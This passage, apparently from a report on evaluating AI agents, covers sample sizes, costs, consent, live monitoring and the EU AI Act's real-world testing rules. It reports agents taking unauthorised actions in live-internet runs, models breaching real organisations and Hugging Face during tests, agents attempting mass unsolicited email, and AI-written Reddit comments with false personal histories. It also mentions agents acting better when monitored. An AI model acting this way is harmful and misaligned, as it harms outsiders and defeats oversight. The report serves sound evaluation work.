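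| Kind of result | Price of one | Price of 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated run | $1.84 | about $1,400 |
| Session with a participant | $100 (assumed) | $77,000 |
| Trial task | $300 | $231,000 |
| Open-world run | $1,000 | $770,000 |

The required sample size depends most on the size of the difference to be detected. Telling 50% from 70% takes 91 sessions per agent, or $18,200 in all, while telling 50% from 55% takes 1,562 per agent, or $312,400. If the airline adopted the stricter threshold of 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new causal claims, the original comparison would need 653 sessions per agent instead of 385.

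The airline could save money by having each participant hold several conversations, as Seshadri and colleagues did. Conversations with the same person tend to turn out alike, however, so four of them are worth less than four conversations with different people. If every participant uses only one of the agents, the required number of conversations grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) · r,

where m is the number of conversations per person and r is the correlation between the results of two conversations with the same person. With four conversations and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.3. Each agent then needs 501 conversations but only 126 participants, and 252 sessions at $100 cost $25,200 instead of $77,000. A similar correlation is a drawback when researchers assign AI to whole developers instead of single tasks, a design that METR (2026) expects to have less power.

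An overall average needs far fewer results per task than a finding about a single task. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* uses three conversations per task, which together give a fairly precise overall success rate. But a single task's measured success rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the results can't reliably show which tasks are hard for people. The researchers chose to cover many tasks for this reason.

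### Using the same tasks for both agents

The calculation so far assumes that each agent gets its own random sample of tasks. One agent may then do better because its tasks happened to be easier. Giving both agents the same tasks removes this source of error. Tasks that both agents solve, or that both fail, say nothing about which is better, so only the tasks on which they differ affect the comparison. Let b be the share that only the new agent solves, c the share that only the old one solves, and d = b − c. The number of tasks needed is about

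(1.96 + 0.84)² · (b + c − d²) / d².

Suppose the new agent alone solves 15% of tasks and the old one alone solves 5%. The difference is still 10 points, but the study needs only about 150 tasks, each done once with each agent. That makes 300 sessions for $30,000 instead of 770 for $77,000. If success with one agent doesn't predict success with the other, the new agent alone solves 30% of tasks and the old one alone solves 20%, and the formula gives 385 tasks again. Pairing therefore helps more when the two agents tend to fail on the same tasks.

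Pairing is harder with people. A participant who has already rebooked a flight with one agent knows what to ask the second, so different people should usually do the task with each agent, and the differences between these people add noise. In METR's first trial, pairing was impractical because a developer who has fixed a fault can't fix it afresh. Becker and colleagues instead adjusted for difficulty using the developers' forecasts of how long each task would take. If such forecasts explain half of the variation in time, a trial needs about half as many tasks.

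Evaluators can also leave out tasks that reveal little. Ndzomga proposes keeping only those that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. Under a common statistical model, the information a task gives about an agent's ability is

p(1 − p),

where p is the agent's chance of solving it. This is 0.25 when p is 50% but only 0.09 when p is 10% or 90%. The filter removed 44% to 70% of tasks and still ranked agents well. When Ndzomga tested reduced sets on agents that hadn't been used to choose the tasks, the best rank correlations with the full benchmark were between 0.90 and 0.96.

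The reduced sets were worse at predicting the scores themselves. The best sets explained 90% of the variation in scores, but this fell to 65% when the new agents used an unfamiliar scaffold, and to 54% in another test. An airline could still use such sets to choose between agents, but not to estimate how many customers will need a clerk. The method also fails when too few tasks are of medium difficulty. SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, has only four tasks in the chosen range.

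Running fewer tasks doesn't always reduce the cost proportionally. In *Evaluating More with Less*, running a fifth of SWE-bench Verified cost between $41 and $80, or 18% to 36% of the full price, depending on how the researchers chose the tasks. *EarlyEval* saves money by predicting a run's outcome from its first steps and stopping the run once confidence in the prediction is high enough. Stopping early is useful for updating a leaderboard, but it would defeat the purpose of a long open-world run, where something unexpected may happen late.

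### One success and a long row of them

An open-world evaluation often has a single result. One success excludes only true success rates below 5%, at 95% one-sided confidence, because an agent with a rate that low would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in one run. After k successes in k runs, the lower limit on the success rate is 0.05^(1/k).

| Successes without a failure | Success rates excluded | Cost at $1,000 a run |
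|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 5% | $1,000 |
| 3 | below 37% | $3,000 |
| 10 | below 74% | $10,000 |
| 59 | below 95% | $59,000 |

A government that wants early warning of app-store spam may need only the first row, because a spammer can try many times. A company that plans to leave an agent unattended needs something closer to the last row. Repeating the App Store test 59 times could cost much less than $59,000 if the agent checked for Apple's answer less often. But Apple's reviewers would have to examine 59 nearly identical apps without having agreed to take part in an experiment.

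### When the trial outlasts the model

Collecting results from people is slow. At ten sessions per working day, 770 sessions take more than 15 weeks. Shared software has made benchmarks faster to run. Kapoor and colleagues cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines at once. A developer may therefore release a new model, and others may benchmark it, before a trial of the old model has finished recruiting participants.

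Guidelines for randomized trials recommend keeping the model's version fixed, but researchers can't always do this. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without notice while keeping its name. Providers also withdraw models. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models from the original τ-bench paper, but it had been withdrawn in October 2025.

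Changing the AI system halfway through a trial doesn't ruin the trial if researchers keep assigning access at random, because participants with the new version have a comparison group from the same weeks. But the overall result then combines the effects of two versions. If the airline's 770 sessions were split evenly between the versions, the chance of detecting the 10-point difference for either version alone would fall from 80% to about 51%.

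The airline could shorten the trial by paying for more sessions per week or by testing only for large differences. It could also run the trial in stages and decide in advance what to do if the model changes. The results may still be out of date when the trial ends, so the airline should first consider whether it could use results about last season's agent.

### When a test reaches people outside it

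In a simulation, many mistakes have no consequences. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card in τ-bench, where the cards and passengers are invented. On a live booking site, the same mistake would charge a real person. In AI Village, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails, according to Kapoor and colleagues' survey of open-world evaluations.

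In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 runs with live internet access, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. That is 8% of runs, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 14% if the runs were independent. At that rate, a project with ten runs would have a better than even chance of at least one unauthorised action. The rate depends on the tasks, the agents and the definition of an unauthorised action, so it doesn't carry over to an agent that rebooks flights.

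Tests designed to be isolated can also put outsiders at risk. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations with faulty settings. OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking abilities. Such disclosures help other evaluators find weaknesses in their own set-ups, but estimating how common these breaches are also requires knowing how many tests ran without one.

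It takes many runs without harm to show that an agent is unlikely to cause it. If 299 runs harm no one, the evaluator can exclude a harm rate above 1% at 95% confidence. After only 20 such runs, the evaluator can exclude only rates above about 14%. Using live runs to establish that an agent is safe would therefore expose many outsiders to it first, which is a good reason to look for dangerous behaviour in simulations before going live.

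Some researchers deliberately experiment on people who haven't agreed to take part. In a study that became public in 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They didn't tell the forum's members, and some comments included false personal histories, including one of sexual assault. The researchers argued that they could test persuasion realistically only if people didn't know about the experiment. The forum's moderators objected that members had come to debate with people and had never agreed to be subjects. After the criticism, the researchers decided not to publish their results.

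The researchers had a point about realism, since people probably read a comment differently when they know it may come from an AI system, but that alone doesn't make the experiment acceptable. They could have recruited volunteers for a copy of the forum and told them that some accounts might be automated. This would have measured persuasion among people on their guard, which is less realistic but still informative.

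### What safeguards cost in realism

Consent changes who takes part as well as how they behave. Seshadri and colleagues gave participants an overview of the study, let them withdraw without penalty and paid them the same amount in every country. People who agree to such a study may be more patient or more comfortable with AI than an airline's customers. Withdrawals also raise the cost. If a fifth of participants drop out, the airline has to recruit 482 people per agent to end up with 385, and the results will be biased if dissatisfied participants are more likely to leave.

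Consent also protects only people the evaluator can identify in advance. When an agent might email anyone or visit any website, limiting its access does more to protect outsiders. An evaluator could give the agent a prepaid card with $50, let it contact only listed addresses and require approval before it buys anything. These limits reduce realism most when the task depends on improvisation. For example, an agent that finds a cheaper flight on an unlisted website would fail the test for a reason that might not apply in actual use. Requiring approval also means that the test measures how an agent and a supervisor perform together, which is fair only if the airline would provide a supervisor too.

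The agent can have more freedom under live monitoring because someone can stop it. During the App Store test, the team checked on the agent only once a day and missed the invented phone number. The survey suggests having a second agent review every action as it happens. A monitor that only watches reduces realism only if the agent knows about it and behaves better as a result. If the monitor blocks actions, the evaluator should record what the agent tried to do, so that a harmless outcome isn't mistaken for good behaviour.

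Warning a company before a test may change the result. If Apple's reviewers had known that an agent would submit an app, they might have examined it more strictly, or approved it to see what would happen. The researchers told Apple only after the run, which gave the company time to prepare for spam but no chance to refuse the experiment. As a compromise, researchers could ask a company's management for permission and request that it not tell the reviewers. The reviewers would still not have consented, but their employer could limit how much of their time the test wasted.

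Telling people they are dealing with an AI system can also change the result, as when some applicants in the recruitment firm's experiment ended the interview. This disclosure makes the test more realistic if the firm must also tell applicants in normal use, and less realistic if it would not tell them. Telling people afterwards avoids influencing their behaviour, but by then anyone who would have refused has already taken part. Publishing the results can also make the test harder to repeat, because future models may be trained on descriptions of it and recognise it.

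### The European rules on real-world testing

Article 60 of the European Union's AI Act covers tests of high-risk AI systems under real-world conditions, outside the supervised "sandboxes" that national authorities set up. In the version adopted in 2024, it applies to the uses listed in the act's third annex, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. The national market surveillance authority must approve a company's testing plan, although no reply within 30 days counts as approval where national law allows this. A test may last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why.

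Participants must give informed consent, with an exception for some law enforcement tests. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their personal data. Qualified people must oversee the test, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. In a hiring test, for example, a recruiter could reconsider every applicant the AI system rejected. This would keep applicants from losing a job because of the experiment, but the company would learn less about what happens when the system's decisions stand.

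Under the act's original timetable, Article 60 applies from 2 August 2026. The EU amended the act in July 2026 and postponed its main duties for high-risk systems, so a company planning a test should check the amended text for the date and the conditions.

The article would probably not cover an airline's booking agent, because changing flights isn't among the listed high-risk uses. Its consent rule protects only the people who take part in a test, so an outside organisation whose server a stray agent breaks into would have to rely on other law, such as rules on computer misuse and data protection.
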